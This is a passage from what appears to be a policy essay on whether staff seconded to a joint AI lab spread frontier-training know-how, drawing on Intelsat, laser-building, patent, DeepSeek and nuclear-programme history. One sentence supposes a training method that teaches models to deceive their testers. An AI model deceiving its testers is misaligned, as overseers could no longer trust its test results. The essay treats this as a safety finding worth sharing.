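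Members could not use this knowledge freely, because the agreements disallowed separate regional systems. In September 1965 the Johnson administration also told government agencies, in National Security Action Memorandum 338, to withhold assistance likely to encourage rival communications satellite systems. American policy was thus to share technology inside Intelsat while making it harder for allies to build competing systems.

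France and West Germany developed a communications satellite anyway, called Symphonie. NASA launched two of them, in 1974 and 1975, after both governments accepted a condition that they not use them to compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. The United States had wanted to keep Intelsat's bar on regional systems, but the permanent Intelsat agreements that took effect in 1973 included a procedure for setting them up. Eutelsat, the European system, had its first satellite in orbit in 1983.

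It is hard to know how much of this depended on what members had learned through Intelsat. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972 but bought it from Hughes, an American company. The history does show that an organization can share information while restricting its use for some years, and that the restriction may give members a new reason to become independent. A joint AI lab that taught its members' researchers while limiting their countries' access to chips could cause similar resentment.

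### Diffusion as a check on power

Diffusion might also reduce the concentration of power, as Rose Hadshar suggested. Abecassis and colleagues report that AI compute is already concentrated, with the United States controlling about 75 per cent of the world's total, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. A country that relies on American or Chinese models could lose access to them or receive only weaker versions. The supplier could also copy the country's data, and the models would reflect values the country had no part in choosing. A country that avoids these problems by using less AI may fall behind economically and militarily.

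A joint lab could recreate the problem among its own members if the host government or the lab's managers took control of it. Former secondees would give the other governments some protection against this. They could judge whether the lab's account of a new model was credible and would know what an inspector should ask to see. If the lab cut their country off, they could start work elsewhere.

The ability to start again would also help a member in ordinary negotiations. In the early 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival to the American satellite system, but they realised that their technology was not good enough and settled for the best terms they could get. A similar threat from a member with several hundred trained engineers might be believable.

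A country's threat to replace the lab would be less believable without chips, because a country with forty good engineers and no large data centre can criticise the lab but can't replace it. A home programme also might not act as a check on anybody. A government might use its returning researchers to build tools for controlling its own citizens, in which case spreading skills would have moved power to another place where it could do harm.

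The main disagreement is over whether one dominant developer is more dangerous than many smaller ones. Suppose a sole developer has a 10 per cent chance of abusing its position disastrously. Suppose also that spreading the technology to ten programmes removes that danger but gives each programme an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent, which is only slightly lower. If each programme's risk were 2 per cent, the total would be about 18 per cent, and members would be safer with the sole developer. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who agree on everything else can make very different guesses.

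Members could get part of the protection with less of the danger by concentrating on spreading skills in testing models and inspecting data centres. A government needs these skills to check whether the lab is keeping its promises, and they are less useful than training skills to someone who wants to compete with the lab. The two sets of skills overlap somewhat, because good testers usually know something about how developers trained the model.

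### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint lab of this more open type with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the European Future AI Initiative will be a non-profit laboratory based on open science. It will take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing and engineering than universities can provide. Its founders want to keep leading researchers in Europe and to encourage new companies. Encouraging new companies presumably requires some staff to leave and use what they have learned.

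The lab will start with more than €1 billion, much less than the €30–35 billion over three years that CFG thought a CERN for AI would need. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of processing time a year for five years on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running day and night.

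If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for the chips that were standard a few years ago, a year's allowance would be about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The lab could then train a model far larger than DeepSeek-V3. But a single run using the whole allowance would still reach only about a seventh of the limit that Forethought's 2026 design would set for programmes outside its project.

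Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says the lab is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027 and will work on frontier models. The official announcement puts the lab's research under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models", so the lab may spend much of its effort on approaches that the leading companies are not pursuing. If so, its researchers would take home less knowledge of how to carry out today's largest training runs and perhaps more knowledge of what might replace them.

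The legal form will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a body through which EU member states run shared digital projects. The Commission has promised to speed up its approval. Paperjam's *IA*, from Luxembourg, reports that each state's exact commitment remains to be settled. The consortium does not exist yet, so its terms on employment, secondment and publication may well be unsettled too. Those terms will greatly affect how widely skills spread. Open science could mean publishing papers some months after the work, or releasing code, data and weights as well. If the lab hires its researchers permanently, fewer of them will go home than if national institutes lend them for three years.

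### Whether a leading lab could stay open

A group that is behind has little to lose from openness. An EU envoy believes Europe has only 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Until it catches up, a lab in that position has few methods that the leaders would want, and it is likely to learn more from every exchange of ideas than it gives away.

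Suppose an outside rival has 15 times the joint lab's compute, which is the ratio between the American and EU shares. The lab then finds a way to make training five times as efficient. If it keeps the method to itself, the rival's effective advantage falls to three to one. If it publishes, everyone, including the rival, can train better models with the same chips. The members might still be glad of that, but the rival's advantage would return to 15 to one.

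CERN is a partial answer, because it has stayed open while leading its field. Its founding convention keeps it out of military work and requires it to make its results generally available. But nobody becomes much richer or more powerful by finding a particle before CERN does, and a physicist who goes home can't build another Large Hadron Collider at a university. A researcher returning from an AI lab may find a usable data centre already in their home country. CERN can be open because there is no serious rivalry over its results, and a frontier AI lab could not count on that.

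The flexible policy of Juijn and colleagues is more promising. The lab could publish nearly everything while it was catching up and become more secretive once it had methods worth protecting. This would work for papers and code it had not yet released, but would do nothing about people who had already gone home. Members that had joined to train their researchers might also object when the lab began to exclude them from its best work. The lab would have to agree on what would trigger the change before any member knew whose secondees it would affect.

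Timing is a problem for the optimistic case as well. A lab that opened in spring 2027 and took secondees for three years would send the first of them home in spring 2030, about two years after the envoy's deadline. Shorter visits, or CERN's practice of letting people continue the work from their own institutes, would spread skills sooner but leave less time to learn what comes only with experience.

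### When diffusion helps and when it harms

The effect of diffusion depends on the lab's aim and on how far the know-how travels.

| Aim of the joint lab | If know-how spreads among members | If it also spreads to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Catch up with the leading countries | Helps | Matters little until the lab is near the frontier |
| Share a cost that no member can bear alone | Matters little, unless members also start their own programmes | Matters little, though outsiders benefit without paying |
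| Keep a lead over countries outside the coalition | Matters little, if members can keep secrets | Harms |
| Be the only frontier developer | Harms | Harms |
| Keep dangerous abilities from spreading | Harms | Harms |
| Prevent one government or company from dominating AI | Helps, if members have enough compute | May help, but more programmes could cause a disaster |
| Make AI systems safer | Usually helps | Usually helps |

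Many proposals combine several of these aims. CFG wants its lab to produce trustworthy AI and to make Europe more competitive, and these two aims could require different policies for the same discovery. If the lab found a cheaper way to train reliable models, it would have a safety reason to share the method with everyone and a commercial reason to keep it from competitors.

Safety research is generally worth spreading because a developer has reason to want its rivals' models to be safe. If the joint lab discovered that a common training method taught models to deceive their testers, its members would benefit from every other developer knowing, since an accident elsewhere could hurt them too. Returning researchers could pass on the warning and adapt the lab's tests to models built differently, and they might persuade a home programme to delay a release when the results were bad. Their help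 is most valuable where the home programme would exist anyway.

Some safety work is harder to share, such as MAGIC's techniques for smaller models and tests of whether a model could help with weapons. The lab could publish the general method of a weapons test while withholding the questions and the model's answers, and a returning secondee could teach the method on the same terms. Separating what safety researchers know about faults from what they know about training is harder, because they often find faults by training models. A secondee with three years of this experience could go home and help make a national model safer or build a bigger one.

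## How much of the ability to train frontier models one person can carry

Nobody has measured how much of a frontier lab's ability to train models leaves with one researcher. The closest evidence comes from other fields, in studies of laboratories copying one another's equipment and firms hiring one another's inventors. The evidence on AI consists of executives' remarks, published training records and studies of who works where.

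### How laboratories learned to build a laser

Harry Collins studied the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970 after two years of secrecy. It ran on gas at a higher pressure than anyone else had managed, which could make it more powerful. It was also small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing perhaps £500 to £2,000. Someone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

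Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He located them by asking at each one who else was working on it. A questionnaire to every physics department, a check of grant applications and a literature search turned up no others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved. It was easy to tell whether a laboratory had succeeded, because its laser either worked or didn't.

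Nobody Collins spoke to had built a laser from written sources alone, even with the help of internal reports, though several had tried. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contains enough to show that the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Go-betweens helped only if they had built a laser themselves. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but no practical experience.

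Some of what visitors picked up seemed too obvious to the builders to write down. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of a scientist working from a circuit diagram, who would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. This is relational tacit knowledge, like the need for gloves when assembling centrifuges, and the builders could have passed it on in one sentence.

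The builders could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One recipient found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought better cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. A returning secondee might likewise bring home a joint lab's mistaken beliefs along with its skills, and a home programme could waste scarce compute on unnecessary precautions.

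Only four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped involved a long stay, such as a visiting fellowship or a student placement. The other eight needed only visits and telephone calls, although the people making them were already experienced physicists. A home programme with good engineers may therefore need much less than a three-year secondment to learn a particular technique. It could also keep learning after the secondment if the returnee stayed in touch with former colleagues.

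Laboratories could limit what they shared without refusing anyone. Some scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which withheld a good deal because visitors didn't know what to ask. The British defence laboratory was much more helpful, apparently because it was so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them. Staff at a joint lab could be just as guarded with a secondee from a rival member, but that would be hard to keep up for three years with someone at the next desk.

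Collins warned that his case probably showed tacit knowledge unusually well, because the field was new and the work was experimental. Software can also be copied exactly, whereas a British group that built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser couldn't get it to work and gave up. Written instructions for the laser also improved. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though the American laboratory that tried to follow it began by telephoning its authors.

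The British defence laboratory and a French one also built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians did, apparently through their own work. Most laboratories learned through personal contact, but the most capable ones might not have taken much longer without it.

### What firms gain from the inventors they hire

Interviews can show how a technique spread but not how much an employer gains from one recruit. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) tried to measure that gain using patents, which cite related earlier patents. They took 3,976 patents filed from 1981 to 1990, each by a single inventor who later moved to another firm, and counted how often the new firm cited each patent before and after the move.

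Firms tend to hire people whose work already interests them, so they might cite a recruit's patents often after the move even if hiring had no effect. Singh and Agrawal therefore matched each recruit's patent with another from the same year and technical class, whose inventor had not changed firms. The hiring firms' average annual citations of their recruits' patents rose from 0.0140 before the move to 0.0396 afterwards, while their citations of the comparison patents rose only from 0.0051 to 0.0061. After further adjustments, Singh and Agrawal put the increase associated with hiring at 202 per cent, roughly a tripling, and at 219 per cent in the journal version (2011).

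The firms could generally have read these patents before they hired the inventors, but they used the patents much more afterwards. This fits Collins's finding that a document is often more useful when the reader also has the help of someone who has done the work.

In a more carefully matched sample of 2,543 pairs, the recruits themselves produced about 46 per cent of the increase in citations by building on their own earlier work. People who had shared a patent with them produced another 22 per cent, and everyone else at the firm produced the remaining 32 per cent. Recruits still accounted for more than a third of the citations eight years after they arrived, although Singh and Agrawal had expected their share to shrink quickly as colleagues learned.

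If AI is similar, a home programme would benefit mostly from its returnees' own work, and would lose much of that benefit if they left. It could spread their skills faster by placing each returnee on a separate team of people who had never worked at the joint lab. But that would break up groups of returnees who already knew how to work together, and their experience of working together may be the most valuable thing they brought back.

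The tripling starts from a very low base, so it amounts to one extra citation per patent about every 35 years, although an inventor may have many patents. Firms also choose whom to recruit, while a ministry normally takes back whoever it lent, so an average secondee might add less than an average recruit. Singh and Agrawal could follow only people who filed patents at both firms, which leaves out anyone who became a manager and taught others. Patents also cover only ideas that somebody has written down, so the data would not include an engineer's sense of how far to roll back a failing training run. The study could therefore miss much of what a returning AI researcher knows.

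### Secrets that fit in a few lines of code

Some of the most valuable knowledge in AI may be very easy to carry. At an event in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Amodei is in a good position to know, but he gave no examples, so the figure is rough. He also had an interest in the subject, as he was asking for more government help against industrial espionage at the time.

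Amodei also said that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, a little faster than the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite. Suppose a secret saves $100 million on a training run that would otherwise cost $1 billion. At the fourfold rate, ordinary progress would deliver the same 10 per cent saving in about four weeks. An engineer on secondment could memorise ten such secrets without much trouble. If each took a tenth off the remaining cost, together they would cut the total by about 65 per cent, equal to about nine months of ordinary progress. Real methods often overlap, however, so ten might save less.

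Using stolen weights at home would take more skill. In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, the host asked Amodei how much tacit knowledge a Chinese company would need to make the most of them. Amodei said that running the model would not be very hard, but that using it to develop the next one would be "substantially more difficult", because its makers had designed it for a different cluster and setup. An algorithmic secret can have the same drawback on a smaller scale. DeepSeek's practice of keeping certain internal values between -10 and 10 is most useful to a team whose model has the same instability, and somebody on that team has to recognise the problem.

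Much practical advice is already public. Meta released a logbook of its engineers' daily work on the language model OPT-175B. In *OPT* (2022), Zhang, Roller and colleagues reported that hardware failures had forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When the training loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how its team trained a three-billion-parameter model. The team had to restart after about a trillion tokens because of a mistake in how its software split the model across chips. K2-Horizon's data, code and logs cover a much larger run.

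Anyone can learn from these records, so staff seconded to a joint lab add only what the records leave out and a sense of which parts to trust. That could still be a lot. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described DeepSeek's methods and noted that the whole training run needed no rollbacks. The K2 Team could read it and still had to roll back its own largest run dozens of times. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison is loose, but a capable team with the published methods clearly still had plenty to work out for itself.

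Frontier training also takes many people. DeepSeek credited 148 contributors to V3 under research and engineering, and few of them can have known the whole process well. Amodei told ChinaTalk that only three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier. Engineers had been moving between American companies for years, so if a few lines of code were enough, more companies could probably have done it. A lack of money and chips may explain much of why so few could, but it doesn't explain why Meta struggled, since it had plenty of both.

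A small group can achieve much more than one person, and Anthropic is a good example. Amodei had been vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with a group of OpenAI colleagues. By his account, Anthropic had its first version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but delayed releasing it by roughly six months. A company with seven founders had therefore built a chatbot that might have competed with ChatGPT in less than two years. But those founders were unusually senior, and the company had also raised money, bought computing and hired other people.

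Few secondees would have as broad a view of the joint lab's work as OpenAI's vice president of research had of his company's. But several team leaders might return to the same member at about the same time, and together they could have the knowledge to carry out most of a training run. The joint lab should probably worry more about that than about a larger number of junior researchers returning one by one.

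### Where DeepSeek's researchers had trained

Another approach is to trace where the members of a successful team learned their skills. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five main papers from January 2024 to February 2025. They reconstructed careers from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications, and found affiliations for 201 of them. The Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford, published their update in June 2026, which added two papers.

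| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| People with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Entire recorded career at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 | 80 |

More than half of the researchers with known affiliations had no recorded time at an institution outside China. DeepSeek's core group had more international experience. Of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers, the update lists ten with only Chinese affiliations.

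Most of those who went abroad came back. In the first study, Zegart and Johnston found that nearly 70 per cent of the 49 people with American ties now work in China; 31 of the 49 had spent only one year in the United States. In the update, 70.3 per cent of everyone who had moved between countries ended up in China. How long people stayed in the United States did not predict whether they would remain, though only 13 had stayed five years or more. If secondees behave similarly, a joint lab can't count on longer terms to make them settle.

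The main lesson for the dispute over joint labs is that a company can get close to the frontier with a team trained mostly at home. A large, well-funded member country might therefore catch up without sending anyone to the lab, and researchers returning from it might only speed this up. This is less likely for a small country without universities and technology companies like China's.

DeepSeek could also learn from foreign companies without hiring their staff. It could read what they published, and OpenAI has accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had not looked closely at the evidence and couldn't say whether the accusation was true. If a rival can learn a lot from a model's answers, a joint lab could lose part of its advantage whenever it released a product, regardless of what its secondees did.

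Neither version measures the know-how that researchers brought back. An affiliation shows where someone worked or studied, and most of the American institutions in the 2025 study are universities. Google appears once, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear. A year at a university can be excellent training in research, but it rarely involves keeping thousands of chips running on one model. The catalogue also relies on publications, so it could miss an engineer who spent five years at a secretive company without publishing.

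The names also present problems. Of the 197 people credited on V3, 30 were listed under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance, and two others were listed in more than one category. The American institutions include a children's hospital, several drug companies and a charity for babies and toddlers. So many language-model researchers are unlikely to have been at such places, and the catalogue has probably confused some of them with other people of the same name. The broad finding that China trains most of DeepSeek's staff would hold despite a few such errors, but the smaller figures, such as those for long stays in the United States, are less reliable.

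### Moves from American companies to Chinese ones

Individual moves seem to offer more direct evidence. After about 17 years at Google, Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025 to lead fundamental research in its AI group. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, moved to Tencent and became its chief AI scientist in December 2025. In *The returnees*, published in Singapore's Business Times, Liu (2026) reported that a growing number of AI researchers were going back to China.

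These two researchers came from companies at the frontier, unlike nearly all the researchers with American ties in the DeepSeek study. Their new employers evidently thought they were worth hiring at a senior level. But both employers were already training large models when the recruits arrived, with many other engineers and a lot of computing power. If ByteDance's next model was better, an outsider could not tell how much of the improvement was due to Wu rather than to Wu's colleagues, more chips or methods that other companies had published.

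Such cases also give a distorted picture of who moves. Journalists notice when a famous scientist changes companies, but they may never hear about the departure of an engineer who knows why a cluster keeps failing. A senior scientist may also have spent recent years choosing projects and managing people, and could be out of practice at running the training software.

A better measure would follow Singh and Agrawal's design. It would track how much compute a programme needed to reach a certain test score before and after a returnee arrived, and compare the change with that in a similar programme that had hired no returnee. Companies seldom publish enough data for this. The members of a joint lab could agree to keep such records for their home programmes, although a government that was using its returnees well might not want its partners to know.

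### When AI does much of the work

At the same event in March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research. A researcher seconded to a joint AI lab might therefore spend most of three years directing AI agents, and would learn different things from the people Collins, and Singh and Agrawal, studied, who did the work themselves.

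If agents do more of the engineering, less of the know-how may be in people's heads. Engineers who divide a model among chips by hand find out why some arrangements are slow, but if they give the job to an agent, they may find out only that it worked. The rest would be in the agent's code, notes and test results, and perhaps in the weights of a private model that the lab had trained on its own research. These are all files, so access controls and device searches can protect them. After going home, the secondee would also lose access to the lab's best model, which might by then have been more useful than any human colleague.

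This would also change the lab's security risks, because knowledge once spread among hundreds of people would be stored together in a form anyone could copy. The lab might lose less with each returning secondee, but one successful theft could be much worse.

A returnee who understood one part of the process could also ask AI agents to help with the others, and would know enough to judge some of the results. If recreating the joint lab's training software took 40 engineer-years, ten returnees working without AI would need four years, and much of the software would be out of date by then. If agents made each returnee five times as productive, the work would take less than ten months.

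The joint lab's staff would have agents too, so the lab might stay ahead. If its private models made its researchers ten times as productive, while the models available to the home programme made researchers there only five times as productive, the lab's lead would grow. But the home programme would still reach any given level of ability sooner than it would have without AI, which matters if some abilities are dangerous even in a programme far behind the leader.

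Which effect is larger depends partly on how good the publicly available models are. If they are almost as good as the lab's private ones, a returnee can use them to replace most of the help they had at the lab. If the lab keeps a much stronger model for itself, cutting off a departing secondee's access to it may limit the loss more than any rule about what the secondee may say.

How much one person can carry also depends on what AI agents do badly. Amodei expected programmers to keep deciding what to build and how to design it for some time, until AI took over those tasks too. In AI research, a comparable skill is choosing which experiments are worth running. An agent can easily suggest a hundred ideas for making training cheaper. A secondee who remembers that the joint lab tried sixty of them without success can save the home programme from repeating them. The secondee can carry that knowledge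 without copying a file, and it becomes more valuable when ideas are plentiful and chips are scarce.

### Compute as the other input

Failed experiments are expensive, and the final training run can be a small part of a developer's costs. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on V3, according to the abstract that Zegart and Johnston reprint. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, based on an industry analyst's estimate that the company had not confirmed. That many chips could supply 2.788 million hours in less than two and a half days, although some of DeepSeek's were unsuitable for training and others were presumably serving customers. Amodei also said that DeepSeek had spent a few million dollars on the model itself and billions on the research and other effort around it. A returnee who knows what not to try can therefore save a home programme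 compute as well as time.

A simple estimate of a home programme's effective compute is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, both as fractions of the joint lab's. If the programme has 5 per cent as much compute as the lab and its methods are half as efficient, its effective compute is 2.5 per cent of the lab's. A returnee who raises its methods to the lab's efficiency would bring that to 5 per cent.

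Doubling the programme's effective compute, as if it had twice as many chips, is a lot to expect of one person. Even then, the joint lab would have 20 times as much effective compute as the programme, down from 40. No amount of know-how about the lab's current methods could close the rest of the gap, so the programme would need more chips or methods better than the lab's.

At Amodei's rate of fourfold progress a year, doubling efficiency saves six months. If the home programme's methods kept improving at that rate and it bought no more chips, it would match the joint lab's present models in about 2.2 years with the returnee, instead of 2.7 years without. If another member had half the joint lab's compute and its methods were half as efficient, a returnee who restored full efficiency there would also save six months, but that would halve the lab's lead over this member, from a year to six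 months.

The joint lab therefore has the most to lose from researchers who go home to member countries with plenty of chips, which in Forethought's design would include the United States.

This changes if the danger threshold is fixed. If a model needed 4 per cent of the joint lab's effective compute to help design a biological weapon, the small home programme in the example would be below that threshold without a returnee and above it with one.

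Know-how can also make up for poor chips to some extent. After the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower communication between chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had noticed early on that there were ways to train around this limitation. The American government tightened its rules in 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. An engineer who has learned to get good results from a slow network could be particularly useful to a country that can't buy the best equipment.

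Amodei still thinks that staying at the frontier depends on chips. He argued at the Council on Foreign Relations that, however efficient the methods become, spending more on chips always produces a better model. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's ability to keep making near-frontier models would depend on how many chips it could get. He is not a neutral judge, because his company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and he has campaigned for export controls. But his argument fits the multiplication above, in which better methods make every additional chip more valuable.

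The limits have recently become stricter. Chinese developers could previously use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

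Moonshot apparently expects to release new models only half as often if it loses the chips, even though its engineers would know just as much. Secondees who went home to a programme with so little compute could help it waste less of it, but they would still have to wait for enough chips to start the next large run.

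## What staff took home from earlier nuclear projects

Scientists have returned home from other countries' nuclear projects and helped their own governments build bombs. British physicists returned from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and French scientists from a wartime laboratory in Montreal. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, left a Dutch contractor to the European uranium-enrichment consortium Urenco and took its plans with him. Britain, France and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons, but it is harder to establish how much these people sped up the work.

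A bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making it is usually most of the work. The weapon then has to bring the material together very quickly. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another, while an implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze a core from all sides at once. Plutonium made in reactors requires implosion because its stray neutrons would make a gun-type bomb fizzle.

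### British scientists and the bomb of 1952

The British team at Los Alamos eventually numbered 19, according to Fakley's short 1983 history, *The British Mission*. They joined existing groups, and six became heads of joint groups. James Tuck suggested explosive lenses, which are shaped charges that focus the blast inwards. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Britain's First Plans for Developing an Atomic Bomb*, William Penney, who later ran the British bomb project, arrived as a specialist in ocean waves and became one of five scientists who made the key decisions about the work's direction. Few researchers seconded to an AI lab would see so much of its work. But none of the 19 joined the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

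The wartime agreement between the United States and Britain let the United States limit Britain's commercial gains from the project, but it didn't stop British scientists from working on a British bomb. The British team was restrained instead by having left its written records at Los Alamos and by a 1946 American law that ended the sharing of weapons information.

An article on tacit knowledge by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, describes what the British team did after it went home. The team hoped to copy the Nagasaki bomb without repeating all the work behind it, so its members compiled a manual from memory and from papers that Klaus Fuchs had removed from Los Alamos. Fuchs had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union, and his spying had given him an outstanding memory of what the laboratory had done.

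Writing down the design took little time. Penney learned in May 1947 that he would lead the project and began assembling a team in June. By 1 July he had finished a paper that described the American implosion bomb, divided up the development work and listed the open questions. Tuck wrote much more detailed notes around the same time.

Building the bomb took another five years. The returnees could list its components and explain how it worked, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found their practical knowledge was patchy. None of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The explosive lenses shrank unevenly in their casts, and engineers filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Penney's team also made changes to the design because it thought taking off with a fully assembled bomb was unsafe. The last change left a two-inch gap around the core, which made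 the bomb more sensitive to faults in the implosion.

In 1944 planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to handle both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone. Most of these people had never been to Los Alamos. Blue Danube, the version of the bomb that went into service, required work by a manufacturer of hot-water bottles and a builder of tank engines. Technicians struggled with its airbags, fuzes and firing circuits, often without knowing what the project was for.

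Britain tested its first bomb off Australia in October 1952. Fakley, a defence ministry scientist who drew on the work of the official historian Margaret Gowing, thought nobody disputed that Britain had benefited considerably from taking part in the wartime project. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that Britain had hoped to avoid repeating the work done at Los Alamos but largely could not. Both views can be right, because the returnees supplied a proven design and a leader who had seen it work, but not the skills of several thousand other people.

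Fakley adds that when Britain and the United States resumed cooperation in 1958, their weapons technology had developed in remarkably similar ways over the previous eleven years. Britain had apparently learned a good deal on its own after its scientists' American experience was out of date.

### French scientists and plutonium

The Montreal laboratory was a British-Canadian project that designed some of the world's first reactors. Its staff included French scientists who had escaped to Britain in 1940 with a stock of heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor. Another member, the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, had trained at Marie Curie's institute in Paris. He spent part of 1942 in Chicago with the American group that had discovered plutonium, then worked in Montreal on separating it from irradiated uranium.

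Britain and the United States had promised not to disclose their work to third parties without each other's consent, and France was a third party. But when General de Gaulle visited Ottawa in July 1944, three of the French scientists privately told him about the bomb.

After the war several of the group joined the new French atomic energy commission. Lew Kowarski, who had led the building of Canada's first reactor, also led the building of France's, which started up in December 1948. Goldschmidt's chemists separated their first few milligrams of plutonium about a year later. The French work is a clearer example of remembered skill than the British bomb, because both men had done nearly the same job in Canada.

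None of this experience was in weapon design. MacKenzie and Spinardi presume that the French developed their own bomb, since they found no evidence of an attempt to copy one. France had plutonium chemists by 1949 but did not commit to a weapon until 1954, partly because of political opposition and partly because many people thought only a superpower could build one. Britain's test weakened that belief. In 1955 France set up two research centres for the bomb, and by 1957 the project employed more than 750 people, not counting those making plutonium. France tested its first device in the Sahara in February 1960.

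Returnees seem to have been most useful in the jobs they had done before. The British understood the bomb but not how to cast its plutonium core. The French could produce plutonium but had to work out how to make a bomb. This modestly supports need-to-know rules, because keeping the British out of the plutonium groups left them with a gap that took real work to fill, though it didn't stop them.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates allow a rough comparison with other countries:

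| Programme | Work began | First test | Years | Staff from an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No |

Britain's was the only later programme in the table whose staff included people who had already helped to design a bomb, and it was no faster than France's. The Soviet programme, which worked from documents Fuchs had supplied, was faster than both. But the dates include the time each country took to make its fissile material. Stalin also gave his programme enormous priority, whereas other British government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff to Penney's programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate from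 these dates how long it takes to design a bomb.

### A. Q. Khan and the Urenco centrifuge

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco, which enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. Each centrifuge's rotor spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in the lighter atoms that a bomb needs. A plant repeats this in a long series of machines. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Gernot Zippe, one of the specialists who had worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union after the war, patented a short and fairly simple version some time after leaving in 1956.

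Khan joined FDO, a Dutch company doing centrifuge work for Urenco, in 1972. He was an employee whom nobody had lent to the company or expected back, but he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. According to The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*, by the time he left he had plans for Europe's most advanced centrifuge and a list of the equipment makers, experts and material suppliers that a bomb programme would need. He flew home with his family in December 1975, when the Dutch authorities were becoming suspicious, according to David Albright's *Peddling Peril*.

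Frits Veerman, a technician and photographer at FDO, noticed that Khan kept asking for more information and warned that Khan was spying. Nobody acted on the warning, and Veerman lost his job. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). An appeals court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons. Prosecutors didn't try again because they had no way to serve a summons in Pakistan and could not obtain the documents he had taken.

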